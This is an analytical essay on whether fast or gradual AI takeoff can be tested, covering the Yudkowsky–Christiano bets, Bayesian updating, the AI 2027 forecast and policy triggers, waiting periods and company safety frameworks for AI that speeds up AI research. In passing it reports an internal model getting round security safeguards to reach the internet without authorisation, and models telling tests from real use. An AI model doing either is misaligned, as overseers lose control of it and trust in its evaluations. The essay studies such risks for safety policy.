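The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) that no observation can refute a claim that something exists if the claim sets no limits on where or when. For example, finding only black ravens can't refute the claim that a white raven exists, because there may be one somewhere people haven't looked. The claim that one day an AI system will cross a threshold and take off abruptly has the same form. A century without a takeoff wouldn't refute it, because the takeoff could still happen later.

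The fast-takeoff view can be refuted if it includes a date or a condition such as "before the world economy has doubled in four years". The gradual view also needs a date or condition, because "one day AI will transform the economy over several years" can't be refuted without one. Popper's objection applies to careless statements of either view, but not to the versions that Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed.

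A more serious problem is that threshold accounts make a claim about loop strength, which nobody has measured directly. The rate of improvement on benchmarks can't replace that measurement because, as Burtsev argues, rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the loop has passed the threshold.

Burtsev would instead use several generations of models to estimate how much each gain in capability raises later research productivity and how much harder the next gain has become. Current tests of AI agents measure parts of this loop, such as whether an agent can reproduce a research paper, but not how much a better agent speeds up the development of its successor. Randomised trials inside laboratories could measure this, so the obstacle is temporary.

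The timing of the evidence is a harder problem. Yudkowsky pointed out that bets on the end of the world can't pay out, and he saw only a tiny benefit in Christiano conceding six months beforehand. Christiano replied that he cared a lot about those six months. Six months of warning would be almost useless for building a new institution but enough to stop a training run, so whether a test comes too late depends on what people have prepared to do with the result.

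### How much quiet progress should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows when ordinary-looking progress is informative. Suppose someone gives the threshold view, including its claim of a quiet approach, a probability of 0.3 and the gradual view 0.7. They think progress over some period has a 90% chance of looking ordinary if the threshold view is true and a 30% chance if the gradual view is true.

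The chance that the threshold view is true and progress is quiet is 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27. For the gradual view the figure is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If progress does turn out to be quiet, the probability of the threshold view becomes 0.27/(0.27 + 0.21), or 0.56. The same method gives its probability if people see early acceleration instead:

| | Threshold view with a quiet approach | Gradual view |
|---|---|---|
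| Probability at the start | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Chance of quiet progress if the view is true | 90% | 30% |
| Probability after quiet progress | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Probability after early visible acceleration | 0.06 | 0.94 |

With these numbers the charge fails, because early acceleration would nearly rule out the threshold view. Acceleration would also be stronger evidence than quiet progress, since it is seven times as likely on the gradual view as on the threshold view, while quiet progress is only three times as likely on the threshold view as on the gradual one.

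The charge that the threshold view can't be tested in advance is correct if both views make quiet progress equally likely. The probability of the threshold view then stays at 0.3 whether or not progress is quiet. This is roughly true over short periods. If quiet progress over the next year had a 90% chance on the threshold view and an 80% chance on the gradual one, a quiet year would raise the probability of the threshold view only from 0.30 to 0.33.

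Quiet years aren't independent of one another, so each one can't be counted as fresh evidence of the same strength. If AI is still too weak to help much with research, for instance, three years in a row will probably be quiet on either view. Multiplying the odds by three for each of those years would raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.92, which would overstate the evidence.

### A slow climb and a jump

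The example treats the threshold and the quiet period before it as one claim, but a person can accept the threshold without expecting the period before it to be quiet. Suppose we split the 0.3 probability equally between two versions of the threshold view. In the first, loop strength jumps past one, and quiet progress is 90% likely. In the second, loop strength climbs past one slowly, and quiet progress is 30% likely, as on the gradual view.

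Early visible acceleration then lowers the probability of a jump from 0.15 to 0.02 but raises the probability of a slow climb from 0.15 to 0.17. The acceleration would be evidence against a quiet approach to a threshold, but the loop might still be on its way past one, so it would be a mistake to conclude that there was no threshold.

People can test for a slow climb before the threshold, because subcritical multiplication should already be speeding up progress. In the earlier example where loop strength rises from 0.5 to one over five years, algorithmic efficiency should grow about 30% faster halfway through than at the start.

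Suppose an institute measures that growth with a typical error of 20% of the starting rate, and finds no increase. This result is about three times as likely if loop strength has stayed at 0.5 as it is under the five-year climb. Someone who gave the climb a probability of 0.3 would lower it to 0.12 after this result, or raise it to 0.57 after a measured increase of 30%. One measurement wouldn't decide between the two possibilities, but several could. Fermi's inverse plot worked similarly, since each new layer of the pile tested the prediction from earlier layers.

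However, a measured increase wouldn't distinguish a slow climb from the gradual view, because both predict amplification and differ only on whether loop strength eventually exceeds one.

If loop strength jumps, there may be no such trail of evidence, and the claim can be tested directly only when the threshold is crossed. Christiano suggested an indirect test. He argued that if AI research can go from having very little effect to having an enormous one, other technologies should sometimes do the same, and people should see examples before takeoff. Yudkowsky could then win credit by predicting more of these jumps than Christiano did. They spent much of their time in 2021 looking for such a bet.

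### The search for a bet

Yudkowsky claimed that AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 had caught people who believed in smooth progress unprepared. Christiano argued that anyone who made that claim should be able to say in advance what would happen next. He offered to bet on almost any topic Yudkowsky chose, because he expected to make better forecasts across the board.

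AI's earnings were the obvious thing to measure, but Yudkowsky didn't expect powerful AI to earn much before takeoff, because he thought regulation and slow adoption would keep it out of most of the economy. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day but then spent years getting permission to sell it. Christiano observed that Yudkowsky's position removed most of the easily specified differences between their views.

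They also tried to find a bet about Codex, OpenAI's 2021 model for writing computer code. Christiano suggested that its value might quickly reach something less than $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. He considered betting on every outcome except steady growth, but they couldn't agree on how to define the two sides of the bet.

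Christiano's figure was too low. Even $10 million in 2021, doubled every year, comes to only $160 million in 2025, and Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its coding agent, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of $1 billion. But AI coding tools became valuable through a series of better products over several years, before any takeoff. That is closer to Christiano's picture than to one in which a prototype goes from useless to overwhelming.

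Yudkowsky offered one general prediction, that the time AI takes to go from barely managing a narrow task to beating the best humans at it would keep shrinking, as it had between chess and Go. Christiano also expected those times to be shorter than the decades chess and Go had taken, so this prediction didn't distinguish their views either.

Another idea was to bet that some trends in a large collection would break upward. Yudkowsky said he would have to bet this way because he couldn't have named Go in 2015 as the place where progress would jump. Christiano was willing if they could find a way to count the breaks, but they never settled on one.

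They did name several signs that would favour one view over the other. The table gives the main ones from Christiano and colleagues:

| Sign | View it would favour | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on a single project to build human-level AI passes $50 billion | Gradual, weakly | Yudkowsky |
| That spending approaches $10 trillion | Gradual, perhaps 20 to 1 | Yudkowsky |
| The AI industry as a whole grows slowly | Fast | Christiano |
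| AI looks very capable but adds little economic value | Fast | Christiano |
| Test results break sharply above the trend for models of a given size | Fast | Cotra and Christiano |

The financial signs have mostly favoured Christiano. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, which planned to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. That is ten times Yudkowsky's lower figure, though Stargate was to be a network of data centres for many models rather than one project. Neither sign is decisive, and Yudkowsky had said that a gigantic project wouldn't shock him.

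The search also showed how poorly each man could predict the other's views. Yudkowsky had said that training a single model for $10 trillion, and ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano replied that he didn't expect many programmers to be paid that much, or a $10 trillion model until after people had faced the main danger from AI. A critic who concludes that a view rules nothing out may only have misunderstood what its supporters expect.

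### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one clear disagreement in the comments under the first transcript. It was about how soon AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of very hard problems for the world's best school students. Christiano thought this was significantly more than five years away, and gave it less than a 4% chance of happening by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

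Christiano then found from past IMO papers that four correct answers were sometimes enough for gold, so he raised his estimate. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives the final odds of an AI winning gold in any year from 2022 to 2025 as 8% for Christiano and at least 16% for Yudkowsky. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve a year's hardest problem, which he chose by a rule based on the problems' positions and subjects.

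Yudkowsky and Christiano scored the bet by comparing the probabilities they had given to the outcome. Taking Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%, a gold would be one bit of evidence in his favour, because he had given it twice the probability that Christiano had (8%). Without a gold, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome a 92% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

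In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its AI system had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Math Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had set out terms for conceding the bet. The system had to exist before 15 July 2025 and earn gold on fully correct answers, but it could write its proofs in ordinary language. According to a reader's comment under Christiano's post, the market resolved to "yes" and Christiano confirmed the result.

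Yudkowsky made the better forecast, but neither forecast depended much on a theory of takeoff. People with either view of takeoff could expect rapid progress in mathematics, and one commenter on Christiano's post thought most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. Yudkowsky also considered a gold medal unlikely.

Christiano had listed further limits of the bet in advance. Investment in automated theorem proving had been low, so a jump there would be little evidence about crowded fields. The field had almost no earlier trend to extend, and the work had little economic value. He called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

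Even so, he had said that losing might raise his probability of a hard, or fast, takeoff from 30% to 50%. By Bayes' rule, that change requires evidence 2.3 times as likely if takeoff will be hard as if it won't. He thought a win for Yudkowsky would suggest that takeoff depended more on engineering effort and social facts than on slow, smooth scaling.

Christiano had also said he would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. This is what happened. In 2025, neither company's system solved problem 6, the hardest by his rule. In 2024, a Google system solved problem 6 but not problem 3, which was the hardest by his rule that year.

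An update to nearly 50% would therefore be too large even on his own terms. The result is good evidence that Christiano had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, but it is weak evidence about takeoff because it didn't measure how much improvements in AI speed up AI research, or whether that effect was growing.

### A fast scenario with dates

Near the end of the second conversation, Yudkowsky suggested that they write down their predictions for AI over the next three years and have someone review them afterwards. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar forecast for a fast takeoff, following a fictional AI company in dated episodes from mid-2025.

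In the scenario AI 2027, AI assistants make a leading AI company's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026. By January 2027 they have tripled the pace of that progress, and in March the company has AI that can do the work of its best programmers faster and more cheaply. Far more capable systems follow within the year. AI 2027 presents this as one plausible path, and some of its authors expected the main events to come later.

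In this scenario, the approach to takeoff is fast but visible, at least inside the company. Anyone with access to a real laboratory could check whether AI had made its algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. Under the assumptions in the previous section, METR's assessment of Anthropic in late 2026 implies a figure of about 2.6, which falls between those values. The estimate is very uncertain, and a much slower takeoff could pass through the same figure. Still, this fast-takeoff scenario included a numerical prediction about the feedback that could have been badly wrong.

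*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the scenario's authors, estimated that the quantitative measures had moved at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If everything had run at 65% of the scenario's pace since April 2025, the programming milestone would move from March 2027 to about March 2028.

This grade is more informative than anything Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on, because the authors made many specific predictions and reported a shortfall. An outside grader would have been better, since combining such different predictions into one figure takes a lot of judgement. The grade also mainly concerns timing. For 2025, the scenario predicts mostly ordinary progress, all of which could have happened in a world heading for a gradual takeoff. The events that distinguish the two views start in 2027.

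A missed date would refute the scenario but not the general view behind it, because its supporters could choose a later date. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists often protect a theory's central claims in this way, by adjusting the assumptions around them. He thought this was justified when the adjusted theory predicts new facts that turn out to be true, but he called a research programme degenerating when the adjustments only explain away failures.

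By this standard, slowing the *AI 2027* timetable to 65% of its original pace would be a reasonable repair if the slower timetable predicted the next two years well. The repairs would stop being reasonable if the timetable needed slowing again after every review and the feedback never strengthened as the scenario required.

Yudkowsky's point about regulation is a protective assumption of the same kind. He had long argued that rules about housing and medicine block useful technology, so he didn't invent it to escape a failed prediction. But it made the fast view harder to test, because it explained in advance why a very powerful AI might have no visible economic effect. The rapid growth of AI revenue counts against that assumption, but not against the central claim that loop strength can exceed 1.

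### The gradual view under the same test

The gradual view also has assumptions that protect it from contrary evidence. Christiano estimated from ratings of playing strength that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend in computer Go. His first estimate had been about five years. He kept his view of technological progress because few people had worked on Go before DeepMind. He argued that large jumps happen mainly in areas with little prior investment, and that companies will be investing heavily in AI well before takeoff.

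That explanation predicts that sharp breaks in AI should become rarer as spending grows. Yudkowsky had a different complaint, that people can always look back and find some measure that rose smoothly. He said that if the world ended as he expected, a survivor could still draw a curve through the last three years and say that everything had been on trend. Christiano answered that his graph of progress in Go dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. The exchange suggests that both sides should choose the measure before seeing the result.

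Christiano also named conditions under which his forecast would fail. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing. Stating these conditions in advance is better than adding them afterwards, but they still let gradualists explain some abrupt takeoffs.

The main weakness of the gradual view is that it includes no prediction of when visible acceleration should begin. In the Bayesian example, a quiet period lowers its probability from 0.70 to 0.44, but a gradualist can reply that the period was too early. Predicting a calendar date would prevent that reply. Tying the prediction to how much of the research AI does would be better still, because automation could progress faster or slower than anyone expects. If AI did most of the work at a leading laboratory and algorithmic progress had barely sped up,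 that would be strong evidence against the gradual view. It would still be consistent with a threshold view with a late jump, and with the sceptical view that the loop stays weak.

Christiano also predicted what would happen when AI takes over from human researchers. In a simplified picture, he expected AI output to double about once a year until then, and the next two doublings to take six months and three months. He argued that AI should overtake people when it is roughly as fast as they are, because AIs that improve themselves more slowly would come first. Yudkowsky doubted that "roughly as fast as the humans" described anything real, since early AI systems would be too strange to compare with people on a single scale.

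Even this test might not produce a clear winner. Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky seemed to allow for any takeoff between two hours and two years, while Christiano thought two hours was impossible and two years was likely. A two-hour takeoff would refute Christiano, but a two-year takeoff would only favor his view without refuting Yudkowsky's. Christiano made the riskier prediction, so he would deserve more credit if takeoff lasted two years.

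The best defence of the fast-takeoff view is that the same feature can make a process both dangerous and hard to test. If the strength of the self-improvement loop jumps late, early signs will be absent because of how AI research works, not because proponents made their theory untestable to protect it. Critics can't treat this absence as evidence of safety, because the fast-takeoff view predicts it. They can still ask for evidence about the mechanism, such as how steeply each new model raises research productivity.

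The gradualists' best reply is that when two views make the same early predictions, the success of those predictions doesn't favor either view. Christiano told Yudkowsky he was willing to accept that they couldn't observe any consequences of their main disagreement in advance, but that Yudkowsky should then stop claiming a better record of prediction. Christiano is right, and the same objection applies to gradualists who count each year of ordinary progress as a success for their side. With the numbers in the example, a long run of such years should make gradualists less confident.

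## Policy when the warning may come late

A rule that waits for a warning helps only if the warning comes early enough for the response to take effect. A laboratory can stop a training run within a day, but governments may need a year or more to hire inspectors, pass a law or agree on limits with other countries. If the feedback from self-improvement strengthens late and quickly, a trigger that would suit most technologies could go off too late for the response to work.

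### Two triggers for the same halt

Suppose the planned response is a six-month halt to training the most capable models, and governments need a year to arrange it. They could start arranging it when overall AI progress reaches twice its normal rate, or when estimated loop strength reaches 0.7. Each estimate of loop strength takes two months to produce.

The table uses the earlier case in which loop strength climbs from 0.5 to 1 over two years, and assumes it keeps climbing at the same speed. Normal progress comes equally from computing power and better algorithms, each of which triples every year. If computing power keeps growing at that rate, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast. The table ignores measurement error.

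| | Trigger on visible acceleration | Trigger on estimated loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger goes off | After 2 years 9 months | After about 1 year |
| Halt can begin | After 3 years 9 months | After about 2 years |
| Compared with the threshold | 21 months late | Just in time |

The trigger on visible acceleration fails completely. Taken literally, the model's growth rate becomes infinite about two months before the halt can begin.

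But the earlier trigger is also easier to set off by mistake. If true loop strength stays at 0.5 and each estimate has a typical error of 0.2, an estimate has a 16% chance of reaching 0.7. With two independent estimates a year, the chance of at least one false alarm within two years is 50%. Each false alarm that led to a halt would delay normal progress by six months.

Measurement error would rarely double the apparent pace of progress, but one very good idea could double the real pace for a while. A halt during that time would lose the equivalent of a year's normal progress, because it would stop work that was going twice as fast. If there is a one in ten chance of this happening within two years, the expected loss from false alarms is 1.2 months of progress, compared with three months for the trigger on loop strength.

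Whether the earlier trigger is worthwhile depends on how likely the climb is. If the chance is one in ten, the trigger is worthwhile only if a timely halt would prevent harm at least as bad as losing about 16 months of progress. If the chance is one in a hundred, the harm would have to be at least as bad as losing about 15 years of progress.

Governments could reduce the harm from a false warning by preparing for a halt before committing to it. The year of preparation leaves time for more estimates of loop strength, and if those were low, governments could cancel the halt. A noisy early signal is enough to justify drafting rules and training inspectors, but a halt should require stronger evidence.

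This works only if loop strength rises slowly enough. If it rose from 0.5 to 1 in six months, the estimate of 0.7 would arrive about seven weeks before the threshold, so only a response that was already prepared could begin in time.

### Smoke, alarms and the evidence dilemma

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is the best-known argument that an agreed warning will never come. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes reacting socially acceptable. Smoke under a door is stronger evidence of fire than an alarm is, but people who see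 it worry about looking foolish if they react.

In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky expected many signs of AI progress but no signal that would make people agree it was time to act. Even leading experts often fail to foresee breakthroughs. According to the essay, Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. In 1939, Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. People outside the leading project know even less, and researchers tend to judge how far away a technology is by how hard their work feels with current tools.

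Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that human-level AI was very far off. When he asked for the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years, they fell silent, and only two eventually offered examples. He took this as a sign that their confidence about the distant future didn't come from any model of progress.

Events in 2026 partly support his argument. His main prediction was that there would be no signal to act that everyone accepts, and there still isn't one. Worrying about self-improving AI has become respectable because the heads of the largest AI companies now do it in public, but the essay allowed for this to happen shortly before the end.

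His argument is weaker against triggers that don't depend on forecasting a date. A government can require a response when a measured quantity passes a certain value without knowing when human-level AI will arrive. One commenter under the essay wrote that people leave the building when a fire alarm rings partly because they have practised since childhood, so institutions might be trained to react to a somewhat arbitrary AI milestone. It would still be difficult to get them to agree on the milestone in advance.

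In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. A critical threshold would make this dilemma worse. Normally, waiting allows some extra harm but yields better evidence. Near a threshold, the clearest evidence is the acceleration itself, and by then there may be little time to use it.

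Testing AI models more thoroughly before release is only a partial solution. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that pre-release test results don't reliably predict what a model will do after release.

### Measures that move early

A leading indicator of the feedback has to change before progress visibly speeds up. Benchmark trends and company revenue mostly lag. Better candidates include the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers and the effect of a new model on the productivity of the teams that use it. Burtsev adds the fraction of AI's potential contribution that reaches successor models, the length of the development cycle, and how much one laboratory's improvements help the others.

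AI companies hold most of this data. Much of it remains unpublished, as the economists' wish list in the earlier discussion of the 2026 evidence shows, though METR says the companies released many useful figures in the months before September.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep some figures private. Burtsev's "open ecosystem" scenario gives another reason, because shared techniques could push the whole network over the threshold. Disclosure rules should therefore cover spending shares and measured effects, but not the methods behind them.

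Giving outsiders confidential access would avoid part of the problem. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants every leading developer to give evaluators access similar to an employee's, modeled on bank supervision. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were an early trial of this and produced a much better estimate of acceleration than outsiders had, but the public saw little of the evidence behind it.

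Any indicator can also lose its value once a rule depends on it. If a laboratory faced restrictions when AI researchers took up a quarter of its research budget, it could relabel some of the spending to stay below the limit. Using several indicators that are hard to manipulate together would be safer than relying on one.

### Thresholds at the AI companies

The leading companies have written rules for AI that speeds up AI research. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

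| Company | Test | Leading or lagging |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Leading |
| Anthropic | AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of AI's own work | Mostly lagging |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model is worth as much as giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant | Leading |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An AI agent is better at research than human scientists | Leading |
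| OpenAI, "Critical" | A generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Lagging |
| Google DeepMind | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Leading |
| Google DeepMind | AI has already made progress substantially faster than in the past | Lagging |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines the twofold test as a doubling of the rate of progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, a ninefold gain overall, then doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year. The company must compare the new rate both with what it would have expected and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without much help from AI. Anthropic says it added a clearer definition in version 3.1 because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean that researchers had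 become twice as productive, which would be a much lower bar.

The rule also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet seen, and it applies only if the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. That last condition is close to requiring a loop strength above one. The rule could give real warning if Anthropic acted on forecasts, but if the company waited for a doubling in the data, the trigger would come late, as in the worked example.

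METR's assessment shows how hard the rule is to apply. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's progress had about doubled, but it was uncertain enough that the company could defend either answer.

OpenAI's lagging test would be met much later. In the worked example, fivefold progress starts about 16 months after the threshold and about three months before the growth rate becomes infinite. OpenAI also requires that pace to last for several months, so the test might not be met in time.

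The leading tests could also be late. Most measure whether AI can replace researchers, but on the earlier S-curve with a steepness of 2, the loop crosses the threshold when AI does only half of the tasks. OpenAI's "High" level is the most likely to be reached first because it requires only a very good assistant. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds meant to warn the company before a model reaches the level it is testing for.

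Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure and that trigger less demanding responses. Such a threshold could be based on how each new model affects research teams, since this measures the feedback more directly than the overall pace of progress does.

### Promises made in advance

Companies that decide beforehand how they will respond don't have to debate it during an emergency. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or even store a model that had passed a danger threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. The company also promised to keep risks acceptable whatever its competitors did.

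In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that promise and its pledge to pause. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Its policy now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will follow some of the recommendations only when it is confident that relevant competitors are doing the same.

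The reasoning is respectable, but the episode is discouraging for anyone who relies on voluntary promises. Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the pledge before anything had tested it. Governments can't plan much around a promise that a company can revoke by publishing a new version.

Conditional promises need a way to check on competitors. Anthropic says a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides, and that several well-resourced laboratories in different countries would have to join. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and the arms treaties that solved comparable problems took decades to build. No one could build a verification system in the months between a late warning and the threshold, which is the best argument for starting before any warning.

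### Small steps and holds

Reactor operators approach an uncertain threshold in small steps. After each step, they wait for the neutron count to settle and use an inverse plot like Fermi's to estimate how much further they can go. A common rule in experiments limits each addition to half of what appears to remain. In the earlier example with 52 layers and a predicted critical size of 60, the builders would add at most four layers, then two, then one.

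The holds also have to get longer as *k* rises, because the count takes about four times as many generations to settle at a *k* of 0.95 as at 0.8. An operator who always waited the same time would underestimate the effect of the last steps, which are the most dangerous.

Amodei proposes something similar for AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls for a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with safety research exempt.

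Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod. Delayed neutrons are a closer comparison, because a waiting period makes each trip round the loop take longer, whereas a control rod lowers *k*. In Burtsev's model, the length of the trip affects how fast a small lead grows but not whether the loop is above the threshold.

A wait slows growth proportionally more when the loop is fast. With a loop strength of 3 and a loop time of half a year, as in the earlier table, a small lead doubles in 9.2 months. A 14-day wait would lengthen that to 9.5 months and a 90-day wait to 11.3. If the loop took only one month and research speed were unlimited, the lead would double every 19 days without a wait, every 28 days with a 14-day wait and every 76 days with a 90-day wait. The rule therefore has little effect today but would have much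 more if the loop became dangerously quick. It is unusually well suited to a late threshold because nobody has to predict when that will happen.

The policy has gaps. A laboratory could improve the software around an existing model, which is the fastest part of the loop, without training a new one. It could also train many models, each only a little better than the last, so that none counted as much more capable. The exemption for safety work is reasonable but hard to police, because an AI system that learns to monitor training runs may also learn to improve them.

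Waiting also conflicts with measuring. A reactor operator uses the hold to learn how close the pile is to critical. A laboratory would learn most by letting some research teams use the new model and comparing their results with those of other teams, but the waiting period forbids this. A small, supervised trial should probably be exempt.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström objects that a 14-day wait per generation is far too short. He imagines a takeoff that runs through six more generations of Claude, to which the waits would add 84 days in total. He compares the AI race to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing down a little doesn't help and the driver needs to stop. He is right about the 14 days, but the comparison fits less well if the waits grow longer as the self-improvement loop strengthens and inspectors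 use them to find out where the threshold is.

Other proposals limit the size of each step. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei suggests checkpoints at which a model that reaches a set level of capability can't advance until its developer has evidence that it is safe. He prefers checkpoints to limits on computing power but hasn't proposed specific levels. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want society to limit how far AI can exceed human intelligence, with new safeguards at each stage. Both plans are based on capability, which can be low when the self-improvement loop crosses the threshold. They would work better if the checkpoints also measured how much the model contributes to AI research.

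### The slowdowns of 2026

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. Their reasons were that no such methods exist and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. One signatory warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse. Of the year's proposals, this one is best suited to a late warning, because it calls for developing the methods before anyone agrees on when to use them.

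In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, argued in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

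That month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of its internal models got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. It said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. A laboratory can evidently stop quickly when it wants to, but an incident prompted this pause, and a self-improvement loop could cross the threshold without causing an incident.

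On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House, as the Associated Press reported. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Auditors could collect the measurements needed for a trigger, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident caused the delay, and that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time.

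Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. The delay seems to have improved Anthropic's security, but there is no evidence that it slowed anyone else. Amodei concluded that only a law could make every company comply.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind these voluntary steps. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, and that the safety standards it hopes they will copy are still far too low.

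### Lower loop strength or a slower pace?

In Burtsev's simplest model, a policy that cuts staff, spending or computing power slows AI progress without weakening the loop. Weakening the loop requires reducing how much AI helps research, how much of that help reaches the next model, or how much laboratories gain from one another's advances.

| Measure | Effect on loop strength | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
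| Delaying a large training run | None in the simplest model | Slower for a time |
| Capping computing power | Usually small, but lower if experiments become scarce | Slower |
| Waiting period before a new model joins AI research | None in the simplest model | Slower growth, especially if the loop is fast |
| Human review of AI's changes to the next model | Lower | Slower |
| Limit on spending to run AI researchers | Lower | Slower |
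| Less sharing of techniques between laboratories | Lower for the network | Slower |
| Publishing aggregate data on automation | None | None |
| Stronger defences outside the laboratories | None | None |

In the earlier example of Burtsev's formula, 60% of AI's potential benefit reached later systems and loop strength was 1.2. If human reviewers approved fewer changes and only 45% of the benefit got through, loop strength would fall to 0.9, which is below the threshold. The laboratory would give up a quarter of AI's contribution.

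Human review takes a lot of time, and the pressure to review faster would grow as models improved. Anthropic already finds that checking code is a bottleneck and has given part of the job to Claude. Automating review speeds up research, but it may also remove a limit on loop strength.

Measures that only slow the pace still provide more time, and they are easier to enforce because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge how much an AI's idea contributed to a model. But the earlier calculations showed that slower growth in people and chips could also make the approach to the threshold quieter, so a cap on computing power should come with better measurement of the feedback.

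### The case against early restriction

Critics of early restriction first object that it could needlessly delay benefits AI could bring, such as faster medical research and cheaper services. People who would have benefited during the delay can't get that time back. Needless delays would also recur. In the worked example, a trigger on loop strength has an even chance of a false alarm every two years, and after a few false alarms, governments might ignore a real one.

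A threshold that nobody can measure is also a poor basis for law. Changing a single input can move the 2026 estimate of loop strength from well below one to above one, and the loop may never cross the threshold. A rule based on a threshold that regulators can't locate gives them wide discretion with few checks on it.

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects to Amodei's plan, arguing that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would be able to stop it. Le Pogam also expects that if only rich companies can afford to follow the rules, the rules will protect those companies from competition. Amodei would apply the law only to the leading developers. This would spare small firms today but could discourage them from catching up.

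Restriction could also shift power to less careful developers. Amodei rejects a complete stop as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that US models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A one-year halt that China didn't join could erase that lead.

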